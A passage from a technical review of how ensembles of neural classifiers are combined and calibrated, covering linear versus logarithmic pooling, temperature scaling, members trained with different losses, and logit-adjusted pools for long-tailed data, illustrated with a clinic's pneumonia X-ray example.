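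On NCI1, even the shared temperature raised the ECE. The held-out set had only about 164 compounds, but a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the ECE was still worse with 20% of the data held out (4.8 against 3.9). There may also have been little miscalibration left to correct. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy would have an ECE of about 3 by chance on the 822 test compounds, and the unscaled pool's ECE was already 2.8.

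Holding out more data also leaves the networks less to train on. On CIFAR-10, the pool's error rose from 4.1% with 1% of the data held out to 4.7% with 20%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out between 1% and 5% usually worked best.

### Underconfident forecasts of El Niño

The clearest recent case of a pool that is more accurate but less well calibrated than its members comes from climate science. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained networks to predict El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate model simulations. Each network took three months of ocean and wind data and gave probabilities for four states, from strong La Niña (the cold phase) to strong El Niño, for each of the next 24 months. A pool averaged the probabilities of 100 such networks, all trained with cross-entropy.

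Averaged over the 24 months, the pool beat every one of its 100 members on accuracy, NLL and Brier score. Most of the benefit had arrived by 10 to 20 members. But the pool's ECE was worse than that of almost all its members. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the pool was more accurate than the best member and yet had a worse NLL and Brier score. (The best member is a demanding standard, because McAfee and Barnes picked it by its score on the test data.)

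The members were already nearly calibrated, so averaging had no overconfidence to cancel. The pool was more accurate than its members, but its confidence could not exceed their average confidence. Temperature scaling the pool, with a separate temperature for each forecast month, returned its ECE to the members' range and removed its short-range deficit in NLL and Brier score.

Some of that deficit arose because each network learned to predict all 24 months at once, and the noisy distant months seem to have interfered with the near ones. When McAfee and Barnes trained separate pools of ten networks for single forecast months, each pool beat its best member. The pools were still underconfident, so the underconfidence did not depend on the training scheme.

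### Which mean is best

All the pools so far in this section are linear. Razafindralambo and colleagues compared pooling rules by varying the order r of the generalized mean, where r = 1 gives the linear pool and r = 0 the logarithmic pool. They trained five ensembles of ten networks each with cross-entropy and measured the pool's cross-entropy on test data.

| Data | Networks | Best order |
|---|---|---|
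| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | about 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) |
| DermaMNIST, skin lesions in 7 classes | ResNet-18 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb, film reviews, positive or negative | Small transformers | 0.6 to 1 |

Neither averaging nor multiplying was best on all three data sets. The theorem in the earlier section guarantees that every order from 0 to 1 beats the average single network, and this held on all three. On CIFAR-100, however, the best order was outside that range. Taking the minimum for each class did worse than a single network, especially on CIFAR-100, where the members can disagree on any of 100 classes.

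Different orders near the optimum give similar combined probabilities. For the clinic's X-ray, with member probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an order of 1.4 gives 0.738 and an order of 0.4 gives 0.771.

Those two figures also show that raising the order makes this forecast less confident, as a temperature above 1 does. Razafindralambo and colleagues did not fit a temperature, so an order of 1.4 may have won on CIFAR-100 partly because the Wide ResNets were overconfident. A sweep that refitted the temperature at each order would separate the two effects. The study also did not report ECE or accuracy, so it can't show whether the best order for likelihood is also best by other measures.

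Some evidence suggests that unbalanced data favour the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic end of the range did better on DermaMNIST, where about two thirds of the images show one common kind of mole and several other classes make up between 1% and 5% each. Razafindralambo and colleagues point to a similar finding in *The effects of ensembling on long-tailed data* by Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023), which compares averaged logits with averaged probabilities. The results varied by data set, but averaged logits did better on the long-tailed ones, where a few classes have most of the examples. That comparison apparently concerned accuracy rather than likelihood. These are only two findings on different measures, so they are a reason to test the logarithmic pool on unbalanced data but don't establish a rule.

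### Members that see different inputs

The choice of pooling method matters more when members receive different information. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, combined networks that each see only one kind of input, such as the sound or the picture of a video. On CREMA-D, a data set of short clips of actors expressing emotions, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging the raw probabilities gave the lowest, and averaging probabilities after fitting one temperature for sound and one for video came in between.

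The two-clue example in the last section suggests why. If sound and picture are independent clues, and all emotions are equally common, multiplying the members' probabilities gives the right answer. The logarithmic pool always ranks the classes in the same order as the product, but the linear pool may not. Suppose the sound network gives (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for happy, angry and sad, and the picture network gives (0.04, 0.36, 0.60). The linear pool picks "happy" with 0.37. The products are 0.028, 0.101 and 0.012, so the right answer is "angry", with a probability of 0.72 after rescaling. The logarithmic pool also picks "angry", though with only 0.53. Real sound and pictures are not fully independent, but they are much closer to independent than the outputs of two networks that look at the same photograph.

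Their calibration results are less one-sided. This table shows some of the ECEs for pools of two networks, without any temperature:

| Data | The two networks | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, equal training data | 11.7 and 11.7 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, one network with 3% of the data | 33.4 and 8.3 | 3.1 | 21.6 |
| CREMA-D, full training data | 24.3 (sound) and 14.1 (video) | 3.2 | 10.1 |
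| CREMA-D, video network with a third of the data | 24.3 (sound) and 47.4 (video) | 26.0 | 12.8 |

The ImageNet rows come from an artificial setup in which Burenko and Vetrov split the training photographs between the two networks and, at test time, showed each network a different photograph of the same kind of object. The two networks' evidence is therefore nearly independent, so the correct pooled probability is more extreme than the one from averaging logits. Averaged logits were still very well calibrated, perhaps because the single networks were overconfident, which would make up for some of the missing extremity.

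In the last row, averaging logits failed badly. The video network's ECE of 47.4 must be mostly overconfidence. An overconfident network has large logits, which dominate the average. Averaging probabilities limits this effect because no probability can exceed 1. The obvious remedy is to give each network its own temperature before averaging the logits, but Burenko and Vetrov's comparison did not include it.

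This case is relevant to mixed losses because two losses can also leave two networks with logits on different scales. Separate temperatures can correct that difference, which a single temperature for the pool cannot. The results of Rahaman and Thiery are a reason to fit a further temperature to the pool afterwards, rather than a reason to avoid separate temperatures.

Wu and Gales did something close to this with different architectures. They calibrated each of their four pools of ten networks, combined them with weights fitted to the held-out data, and then calibrated the combination again. The weights were 0.49 for the Wide ResNets, 0.30 and 0.19 for the DenseNets, and 0.02 for LeNet. The final temperature reduced the combination's ECE from 2.2 to 1.2 and its NLL from 0.577 to 0.570. The calibrated Wide ResNets alone had an ECE of 1.8 and an NLL of 0.612. Accuracy was 83.5% for the Wide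 ResNets and 83.8% for the combination. Mixing architectures therefore improved the probabilities noticeably but barely changed accuracy, although the combination also had four times as many networks as the Wide ResNet pool.

### Training on the pooled output

In the experiments above, the networks are trained separately and their forecasts are pooled afterwards. The pool can also be part of the training objective, so that the networks learn together to minimise the loss of their combined forecast. The pool may then be calibrated while its members are not, because the loss doesn't measure them separately.

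With a logarithmic pool and two classes, the loss depends only on the average of the members' log-odds. Suppose 80% of a group of similar X-rays show pneumonia. Members with log-odds of 6 and −3.2 average 1.4, so the pooled probability is 0.80. The loss is then as low as it can be, so training doesn't correct either member, even though one gives 0.998 and the other gives 0.04. A clinic could use this pool, but it couldn't rely on one member if the other broke down, or switch to a linear pool, which would give 0.52.

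A linear pool inside the objective has a related problem. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities that two members give the true class. The pool's cross-entropy is −ln((p_1 + p_2)/2), and its slope with respect to the first member's logit for the true class is

−(p_1 / (p_1 + p_2)) × (1 − p_1)

The factor (1 − p_1) is the size of the slope when the member trains alone. Pooling multiplies it by the member's share of the total probability on the true class. If the members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weaker one gets a tenth of the correction it would get from its own loss. It learns little from cases the other member already handles, and its own probabilities on those cases can stay wrong.

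One remedy is to add each member's cross-entropy to the pooled loss. All the terms are lowest when every member gives the true probabilities, so the combined loss penalizes members for drifting in opposite directions.

Joint training has worked poorly in practice. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite Jeffares and colleagues (2023), who describe a failure they call *learner collusion*, in which the members learn to disagree in ways that raise measured diversity without improving predictions on new cases. Burenko and Vetrov also cite evidence that a joint loss makes ensembles worse, and they train their networks independently.

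A milder approach is to train the members separately but use the pool's performance to decide how. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this with *early stopping*, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. They stopped all the networks when the pool's NLL stopped improving, instead of stopping each one at its own best point, so the networks trained for longer. The pool's error and NLL improved on all four tasks, and its ECE improved on three and held steady on NCI1. The single networks also made fewer mistakes, but their NLL and calibration generally got worse. Temperature scaling the pool afterwards gave no significant benefit, presumably because the longer training had made the members overconfident enough to offset the drop in confidence from averaging.

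Using the pool's NLL to choose the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting, gave smaller and less consistent gains. On CIFAR-10, the best setting was weaker for a pool of four networks than for a single network, and using it lowered the pool's ECE from 0.9 to 0.6. On Covertype, choosing the strength this way lowered the error from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the ECE from 0.1 to 0.4. On AG News, the best setting was the same for one network as for a pool of eight.

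Pooling also hides much of its members' overfitting. Without weight decay, a single network trained on AG News had an error of 12.1%, an NLL of 1.09 and an ECE of 10.3. A pool of eight such networks had an error of 7.8%, an NLL of 0.33 and an ECE of 2.9. A pool with well-chosen weight decay had a similar error, 7.6%, but a much lower NLL, 0.23.

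## Experiments with members trained under different losses

Far fewer experiments mix losses within a pool, and most of them measure only accuracy. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2021) came closest to the clinic's situation in *Novel loss functions for ensemble-based medical image classification*. They trained one network architecture on one set of chest X-rays with twelve different losses, then pooled the best models.

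### Twelve losses on one set of X-rays

The X-rays came from children aged 1 to 5 and showed normal lungs, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. Rajaraman and colleagues used 5,232 images for training, holding out a tenth of them for validation, and 624 for testing. Seven of the losses were already in use: cross-entropy, focal loss, KL divergence, hinge loss, label-smoothed versions of cross-entropy and focal loss, and a "calibrated" cross-entropy. Rajaraman and colleagues designed the other five as variants of these. "Calibrated" here means that the loss penalizes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each batch of training images, not that the finished model is calibrated. They report no ECE, NLL or Brier score for any model or pool.

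| Model or pool | Accuracy | Correct out of 624 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated cross-entropy (best single network) | 93.43% | 583 |
| Cross-entropy | 92.79% | 579 |
| KL divergence | 92.31% | 576 |
| Focal loss (worst single network) | 90.54% | 565 |
| Top five, plain average | 92.95% | 580 |
| Top five, majority vote | 93.27% | 582 |
| Top five, small network trained on their outputs | 92.79% | 579 |
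| Top five, average with fitted weights | 93.59% | 584 |

The pool with fitted weights classified one more X-ray correctly than the best single network, and the plain average classified three fewer. Differences this small can easily be chance. The networks trained with KL divergence and cross-entropy also differed by three X-rays, even though the two losses are the same with ordinary labels, because a label that puts probability 1 on the true class has no entropy. Rajaraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the pooling methods.

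Comparing the pools with the best single network is a little unfair to the pools, because Rajaraman and colleagues picked the top networks by their scores on the test images, which favours networks that were lucky on those images. But even the average member did as well as the pool. The five members got 580.6 X-rays right on average, and the plain average of their probabilities got 580. The same selection inflates the scores of all five members, so the true gain from pooling may be slightly above zero. One likely reason pooling helped so little is that all twelve networks started from the same pretrained layers, which had already learned to outline lungs, so they had less room to develop different errors.

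The fitted weights are more informative about the losses than the accuracies are, because they are chosen to minimise cross-entropy and so depend on the full probabilities each member gives. The calibrated cross-entropy network got a weight of 0.41, the label-smoothed focal network 0.40, and a cross-entropy network with a penalty on confident outputs 0.19. A fourth network got 0.004, and the network trained with a calibrated hinge loss got almost zero.

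This pattern is plausible given how each loss affects the probabilities, although Rajaraman and colleagues don't discuss it. With two classes, the hinge loss applied to probabilities is equivalent to mean absolute error, so it pushes a model towards certainty, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily when the model is wrong. Smoothing the labels by 0.2 over three classes has the opposite effect, since it trains a network to give every class a probability of at least about 0.07. With a weight of 0.40, such a member keeps the pool's probability for the true class above roughly 0.027, and the pool's cross-entropy below about 3.6, however wrong the others are. The smoothed network may therefore have received its large weight because its probabilities were less extreme, rather than because it added information the others lacked. Rajaraman and colleagues don't say which images they used to fit the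 weights. If they used the test images, the advantage of one X-ray means even less.

They got their highest score, 586, by combining the networks' internal features rather than pooling the five networks' probabilities. They joined the features of the top three networks and, separately, of the top five, trained new output layers on each set, and averaged the two results.

### Whether the loss changes which cases a model gets wrong

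A pool can only correct a member's mistake if another member gets that case right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the opportunity for this as the share of test images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of partners on ImageNet, and some partners happen to be almost equally accurate on their own, which makes them easy to compare:

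| Partner | What differs from the ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Only one of the two right | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Learning rate | 75.6% | 8.9% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Label smoothing of 0.5 | 75.5% | 10.3% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 75.6% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
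| ALIGN | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

SimCLR first learns, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, and then trains on the ImageNet labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures to their captions, using much larger datasets from outside ImageNet.

The label-smoothing row is the clearest test of changing the loss, because the architecture and data stay the same. The two models' errors differed slightly more than when only the learning rate changed, but the pair gained less than 0.2 points, or about 80 of the 50,000 test images. Across the eight smoothing strengths that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried, pairs scored between 76.8% and 77.4%, while a pair differing only in random seed scored 77.3%. Label smoothing therefore brought no more benefit than training a second copy with a different seed.

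SimCLR's errors differed more, but several partners that differed only in architecture did better, helped by their higher individual accuracy. The largest gains came from CLIP and ALIGN, whose data differed as well as their objective. A change of objective as large as SimCLR's affects what a network learns about images, whereas replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score or focal loss is much more like label smoothing.

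Pairs with different training were also right more often when only one member was right. By a rough calculation from these figures, the pair of ResNet-50s was right on about 60% of such images, and the pair with ALIGN on about 80%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. CLIP was better at man-made objects and the ResNet-50 at natural ones, and each was usually the more confident model on the images that only it got right.

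The loss had a more reliable effect on the temperatures fitted before pooling. The standard ResNet-50 needed a temperature of 1.1, so it was slightly overconfident. Its label-smoothed versions needed 0.9 with the weakest smoothing and 0.7 or 0.8 with stronger smoothing, so they were underconfident. After scaling, equal weights on the logits were close to the best possible. Giving each model more weight on the classes it specialised in added fewer than 15 correct classifications for the pair with CLIP-S.

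Without temperature scaling, the training losses would have determined the members' weights. Komisarenko and Kull's CIFAR-10 networks, for example, have temperatures of 1.72 for cross-entropy and 0.77 for focal loss with γ = 3. An equal average of their raw logits gives the cross-entropy network 1.72 / (1.72 + 0.77), or 69%, of the total weight, although there is no evidence that it is the better model.

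### Pairs with different training objectives

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested how much this scaling matters. They paired a standard model with a "robust" one, whose training discourages it from using clues that won't hold elsewhere. In many of their pairs the two models differ in their inputs or in which layers were trained. In the five pairs below, the objectives differ:

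- For iWildCam, which consists of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the robust model's loss includes a penalty on differences between the features of photographs from different locations.
- For Waterbirds (bird photographs), CivilComments (online comments) and MNLI (pairs of sentences), the robust model's loss gives extra weight to examples that break a misleading pattern, such as a landbird photographed over water.
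- For ImageNet, the standard model is a CLIP network trained further on ImageNet labels, and the robust model is CLIP without that training.

The table gives accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data. Kumar and colleagues calibrated each member by choosing the temperature that made its average confidence equal its accuracy.

| Data | Standard model | Robust model | Raw logits averaged | Calibrated logits averaged | Calibrated probabilities averaged |
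|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 82.4% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.8% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 68.4% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Calibrating the members before pooling them helped on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where one member was much weaker than the other, and made almost no difference on the other datasets. The pool clearly beat both of its members only on iWildCam. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, one member alone did better than the pool.

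The last two columns agree to within 0.3 points, and they must be identical on Waterbirds and CivilComments, which have two classes. With two classes and equal weights, the logarithmic pool of two members favours the first class when their log-odds sum to more than 0. This is equivalent to their probabilities for that class summing to more than 1, which is when the linear pool favours it. The two rules therefore give any pair of binary classifiers the same accuracy, whatever losses they were trained with.

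Unlike Rajaraman and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues also compared mixed pairs with pairs of models of the same kind. On the data sets where they had several copies of each model, calibrated mixed pairs averaged 91.8%, against 90.7% for two standard models and 89.7% for two robust ones. But the models in each mixed pair differed in their inputs or trained layers, not in their losses.

These results seem to conflict with Rahaman and Thiery's, in which calibrating members before averaging gave the worst pool. But their networks differed only by chance and were all overconfident to about the same degree, so giving each network its own temperature did not change their relative weights. Rahaman and Thiery also judged the pool by its calibration, while Kumar and colleagues judged theirs by accuracy.

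A temperature fitted on one population may also be wrong for another. After calibration, Kumar and colleagues' standard and robust models had average ECEs of 1.6 and 2.3 points on familiar data, but 11.3 and 6.8 on data from new places or in new styles. On satellite measurements of land cover, the robust model was 5 points more accurate than the standard one in a new region, yet 6 points less confident. Calibrating the members on familiar data still raised the pool's average accuracy on the changed data from 73.1% to 74.7%, while tuning the pool's weights for accuracy on familiar data gave only 72.1%. On the changed data, averaging probabilities was a little more reliable than averaging logits. Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests the reverse, but it assumes that the members are calibrated and have independent evidence, and probably neither was true on the changed data.

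### Outlining organs and tumours

Mixing losses makes sense for programs that outline organs on scans, because Dice loss gives better outlines and cross-entropy usually gives better probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks with each loss on scans of brain tumours, hearts and prostates. They then averaged the probabilities of 50 networks trained with the same loss. The figures below are for the region around the organ or tumour, with ECE in percentage points.

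| Task and loss | NLL: one network | NLL: pool of 50 | ECE: one network | ECE: pool of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.29 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Brain, Dice | 0.62 | 0.31 | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| Prostate, cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.16 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Prostate, Dice | 0.74 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

(The published rows for the heart networks trained with Dice loss repeat the brain figures exactly, so at least one set must be a mistake. The low ECE of the single prostate network trained with Dice loss also contradicts the text, which has cross-entropy ahead on ECE in all three tasks.)

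Pooling almost eliminated the difference in NLL between networks trained with Dice and those trained with cross-entropy. Each Dice-trained network's output for a pixel is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but the share of 50 networks with outputs near 1 can take intermediate values and behave like a probability. Pooling just five networks cut the NLL of the Dice models by 44% to 66%, depending on the task. The pooled Dice networks also still produced better outlines than the pooled cross-entropy networks. On the prostate, their overlap with the expert's outline was 0.90, against 0.87 for cross-entropy, where 1 is perfect.

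The cross-entropy networks were less well calibrated than a proper loss would suggest, probably because Mehrtash and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If 5% of pixels belong to the prostate, that weighting would give a pixel with a true probability of 0.30 a predicted probability of about 0.89. Mehrtash and colleagues didn't pool Dice networks with cross-entropy networks. The similar NLLs suggest that a mixed pool would improve calibration little, though it might be the best choice for someone who could use only two or three networks.

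As a preparatory step, Rajaraman and colleagues trained five networks to outline the lungs on X-rays, each with a different loss, and kept only the pixels that the best three all marked. Those three used variants of the Dice loss, one of them combined with cross-entropy. The intersection over union (the area shared by the predicted and true lungs divided by the area that either covers) was 0.952, not significantly different from the 0.951 of the best single network. Requiring all three to agree discards information about how many networks marked each pixel.

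### Varying the loss on purpose

*Calibrating Ensembles for Scalable Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning-based Medical Segmentation* (Buddenkotte, Escudero Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) uses different losses to extract a probability from networks that only give yes or no answers. As a simplified example, suppose that a measurement x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for healthy tissue and on 1 for tumours, and that both kinds of tissue are equally common. The true probability of a tumour is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which rises smoothly with x.

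Networks that differ only in random seed all learn to switch from "no" to "yes" near x = 0. Their average vote therefore jumps from 0 to 1 there, which is a poor copy of the curve. A network whose loss counts a missed tumour four times as heavily as a false alarm instead switches where the true probability is 0.2, at x = −0.69. One with the opposite preference switches where it is 0.8, at x = 0.69. With those two and an evenly balanced network, the votes divide the cases into four groups:

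| Networks that vote "tumour" | Cases that are tumours |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The most sensitive one | 34% |
| The most sensitive one and the balanced one | 66% |
| All three | 93% |

Weights of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.27 on the three votes reproduce the last three rows, but they can't reproduce the first because the weighted sum is 0 when no network votes yes. This is a linear pool with fitted weights that need not sum to 1. It works because the members' losses set their thresholds at different points on the same probability scale.

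Buddenkotte and colleagues combined seven networks, each trained with a different loss. Every loss was a sum of cross-entropy and Dice, with an adjustable preference for finding every tumour or avoiding false alarms. In the cross-entropy part, the weight on tumour tissue was about 400 times greater for the most sensitive network than for the least sensitive one. They fitted the weights for combining the networks on training scans, using predictions from networks that hadn't seen the scan. Each new loss required repeating only the last of four training stages, which reduced the computing needed.

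On test scans of ovarian cancer and kidney tumours, the resulting probabilities followed the observed frequencies more closely than two alternatives. One was the average of seven reseeded networks, and the other was a single network run seven times with random parts switched off. The evidence is a set of calibration curves, without an ECE. When all seven differently trained networks marked a spot as kidney tumour, they were right 98% of the time, against 92% for the reseeded networks. (The column headings of the published table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the text.)

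However, the comparison weighted the reseeded networks' votes equally instead of fitting them to observed frequencies, and it did not include an ordinary network with temperature scaling. The results therefore support varying the loss rather than reseeding when the members give only yes or no answers. They don't show that seven such networks are better than one trained with a proper loss and giving calibrated probabilities. A clinic that already has usable probabilities from its models has little reason to turn them into votes before combining them.

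### Forecasts of a whole distribution

Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, trained three kinds of network to forecast the distribution of wind gust speeds over Germany, each with a different loss. The first predicts the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution and minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which sums the squared error of the forecast probabilities over all thresholds. The second predicts a curve of quantiles and minimises a quantile loss. The third predicts probabilities for intervals of wind speed and minimises cross-entropy.

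These would be good members for a mixed pool, but Schulz and Lerch never combined them. Each of their pools contained 2 to 40 networks of one kind, trained with different random seeds. They compared the linear pool with averaging the members' quantiles, which makes sense only for ordered quantities. If two members forecast bell curves centred on 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 8.5, still with a standard deviation of 1.

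Quantile averaging usually did better than the linear pool. On the wind gusts, the linear pool improved the CRPS of the first two kinds of network by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging improved it by more. Schulz and Lerch recommend quantile averaging only for networks with the same model and data. They suggest that if the members differ in kind, the linear pool's separate peaks might represent the possible outcomes better than one peak in the middle, at wind speeds to which neither member gives much probability. They didn't test this. They also found that pooling generally left the ranking of the three kinds of network unchanged and couldn't always correct large systematic errors.

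### The missing experiment

No study published as of 2026 seems to have trained the same network with cross-entropy, the Brier score and focal loss, combined the members with linear, logarithmic and extremized pools, and measured the calibration of the results, though a paper on another subject may include such a comparison. The closest studies each lack part of it. Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measured calibration under several losses but did not pool the models. Razafindralambo and colleagues compared pools, but all the members used cross-entropy. Rajaraman and colleagues combined models trained under different losses but did not measure calibration.

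In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained three networks with different architectures but the same training set-up on 962 images of cervical cells, then averaged the probabilities of the best two and of all three. Before temperature scaling, the ECE was 7.3 points for the best network, 8.0 for the pool of two and 8.4 for the pool of three. Accuracy was above 99%, so nearly all of this error must be underconfidence, and averaging made it slightly worse. Temperature scaling cut the ECEs to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. They apparently scaled the networks before averaging them, since the accuracy of the three-network pool changed, and applying a temperature after averaging can't change accuracy. Separate temperatures did little harm here, presumably because such accurate networks rarely disagree.

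The missing experiment would require training nine networks on CIFAR-100, three for each of the three losses, which takes little compute by current standards. It would compare pools of three networks trained with one loss against pools with one network from each loss, to separate the benefit of mixing losses from the benefit of having three networks. Each member would need its own temperature so that the loss doesn't accidentally set the members' weights, and each pool would need a final temperature. The results would have to include NLL and the Brier score as well as ECE, because the linear and logarithmic pools will often have the same top class and differ only in the probabilities.

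## Models trained for different class frequencies

Theory shows which pooling rule to use for one kind of mixed-loss pool, in which the models see the same images but their losses are designed for different class frequencies. A logarithmic pool of these models can give exactly the right probabilities where a linear pool doesn't.

This section covers *long-tailed* data, where a few classes have most of the examples. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-100-LT, a subset of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 500 training images and the rarest has 5, an imbalance ratio of 100. The test set has the same number of images in every class. A network trained with plain cross-entropy learns the class frequencies of the training set, so it predicts the common classes too often on the test set.

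### A loss with a chosen target

The remedy is a *logit-adjusted loss*. Let π_k be the share of training images in class k, and let P(x | k) be the probability of seeing image x among images of class k. By Bayes' theorem, the true probability of class k in the training data is proportional to P(x | k) × π_k. During training, the loss adds a term to each logit z_k before the softmax:

z_k + (1 − λ) ln π_k

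Cross-entropy is lowest when the adjusted logits match the true training probabilities, so

z_k + (1 − λ) ln π_k = ln P(x | k) + ln π_k + constant

and therefore

z_k = ln P(x | k) + λ ln π_k + constant

The clinic then uses z_k without the added term, which gives a model for a population in which class k has frequency proportional to π_k^λ. With λ = 1 the loss is plain cross-entropy, and the model keeps the training frequencies. With λ = 0 (often called *balanced softmax*) it treats all classes as equally common, and with λ = −1 it treats the rarest training classes as the most common.

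The adjustment can greatly affect accuracy. Sarkar trained networks on an artificial ten-class sample with an imbalance of 30. The network trained with cross-entropy classified about 16% of a balanced test set correctly, compared with 63% for the network trained with the logit-adjusted loss with λ = 0. The cross-entropy network had a small ECE, but only because its forecasts were close to uniform.

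### How the biases cancel

Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, train several members with different values of λ and average their logits. They call the method BalPoE. If member i has λ_i, and λ̄ is the average of the λ_i, the formula above gives

average z_k = ln P(x | k) + λ̄ ln π_k + constant

The logarithmic pool therefore behaves like a single model trained with λ̄. If the λ_i average to zero, the pool is balanced, no matter how biased its members are. This result is the main theorem behind BalPoE.

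For example, suppose that 90% of the clinic's training X-rays show healthy lungs and 10% show pneumonia. A new X-ray is twice as likely among pneumonia patients as among healthy people. Three members, all trained perfectly, give these answers:

| λ | Class frequencies the member assumes | Odds of healthy lungs | Probability of healthy lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 9/1 × 1/2 = 4.5 | 0.818 |
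| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.333 |
| −1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1/9 × 1/2 = 0.056 | 0.053 |

The probability under balanced classes is 0.333. The logarithmic pool gives exactly this, because the geometric mean of the three models' odds (4.5, 0.5 and 0.056) is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.333. The linear pool gives 0.40.

With two classes, this linear pool still picks the right class, but with more classes it may not. Suppose healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia have training frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the evidence from an X-ray favours them in the ratio 3 to 4 to 3. The logarithmic pool gives the balanced probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The linear pool gives 0.39, 0.21 and 0.39, so it ranks bacterial pneumonia, the right class, last. This happens because each of the two biased members gives a very high probability to a different wrong class,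 and the linear pool averages in both.

The cancellation depends on the λ_i, and it fails for the clinic's pair of one cross-entropy model and one balanced model. Their λ̄ is 0.5, and the logarithmic pool gives the X-ray a 0.60 probability of healthy lungs. That would be right for a clinic where 75% of X-rays are healthy, a rate that may not match any real clinic. It is safer to correct each member before pooling, as with focal loss. Subtracting λ_i ln π_k from each member's logits turns all three answers in the table into 0.333, so any pool returns 0.333.

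A clinic also has to adjust a balanced answer for how common each class is among its own patients. If 70% of its X-rays are healthy, it multiplies the balanced odds of 0.5 that an X-ray is healthy by 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.54. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues make this correction by adding the logarithm of the test frequencies to the pooled logits. On CIFAR-100-LT, it raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.3% on a test set skewed 50 to 1 in the same direction as the training data, and from 36.1% to 46.1% on one skewed 50 to 1 in the opposite direction.

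### What the members have to get right

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues call the theorem's main condition the *calibration assumption*. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that every member has learned the true training probabilities for every image. A member that predicts the class frequencies for every X-ray is calibrated, but its corrected forecast is always 50%, so pooling it with a good member halves the good member's log-odds.

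If the strong condition holds, all the members contain the same information, and a single model with λ = 0 would give the same answer as the pool. So the theorem explains why a pool of biased members can be unbiased, but it gives no reason to expect such a pool to beat a pool of balanced members.

It does show what overconfidence does to the pool, though. Suppose that every member's log-probabilities for the training data are too large by a factor a. Repeating the derivation gives

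average z_k = a ln P(x | k) + (a − 1 + λ̄) ln π_k + constant

With λ̄ = 0 and a above 1, a bias of (a − 1) ln π_k towards the common classes remains. If a is 1.25, the pool in the example gives healthy lungs, the common class, 0.42 instead of 0.333, and 0.63 instead of 0.50 for an X-ray with no evidence either way. Temperature scaling the finished pool can't fix this, because it never changes which class ranks highest. Each member's training-time probabilities need temperature scaling before the class frequencies are removed.

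The formula also implies that overconfident members need a λ̄ of 1 − a, which is below zero. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues found something similar when they varied λ̄ on CIFAR-100-LT. For members with ordinary training, the best value was −0.25, which would fit a = 1.25, and for better-calibrated members it was near zero.

Two other assumptions are less likely to hold for rare classes. The first is that P(x | k) is the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of training images may represent a rare class badly, so correcting for frequency alone is not enough. The second is that the model has learned exactly the frequencies π_k. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the learned frequencies from the model's average predictions and corrects for those. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT,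 a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist 2018, a set of photographs of 8,142 species.

### What BalPoE achieved

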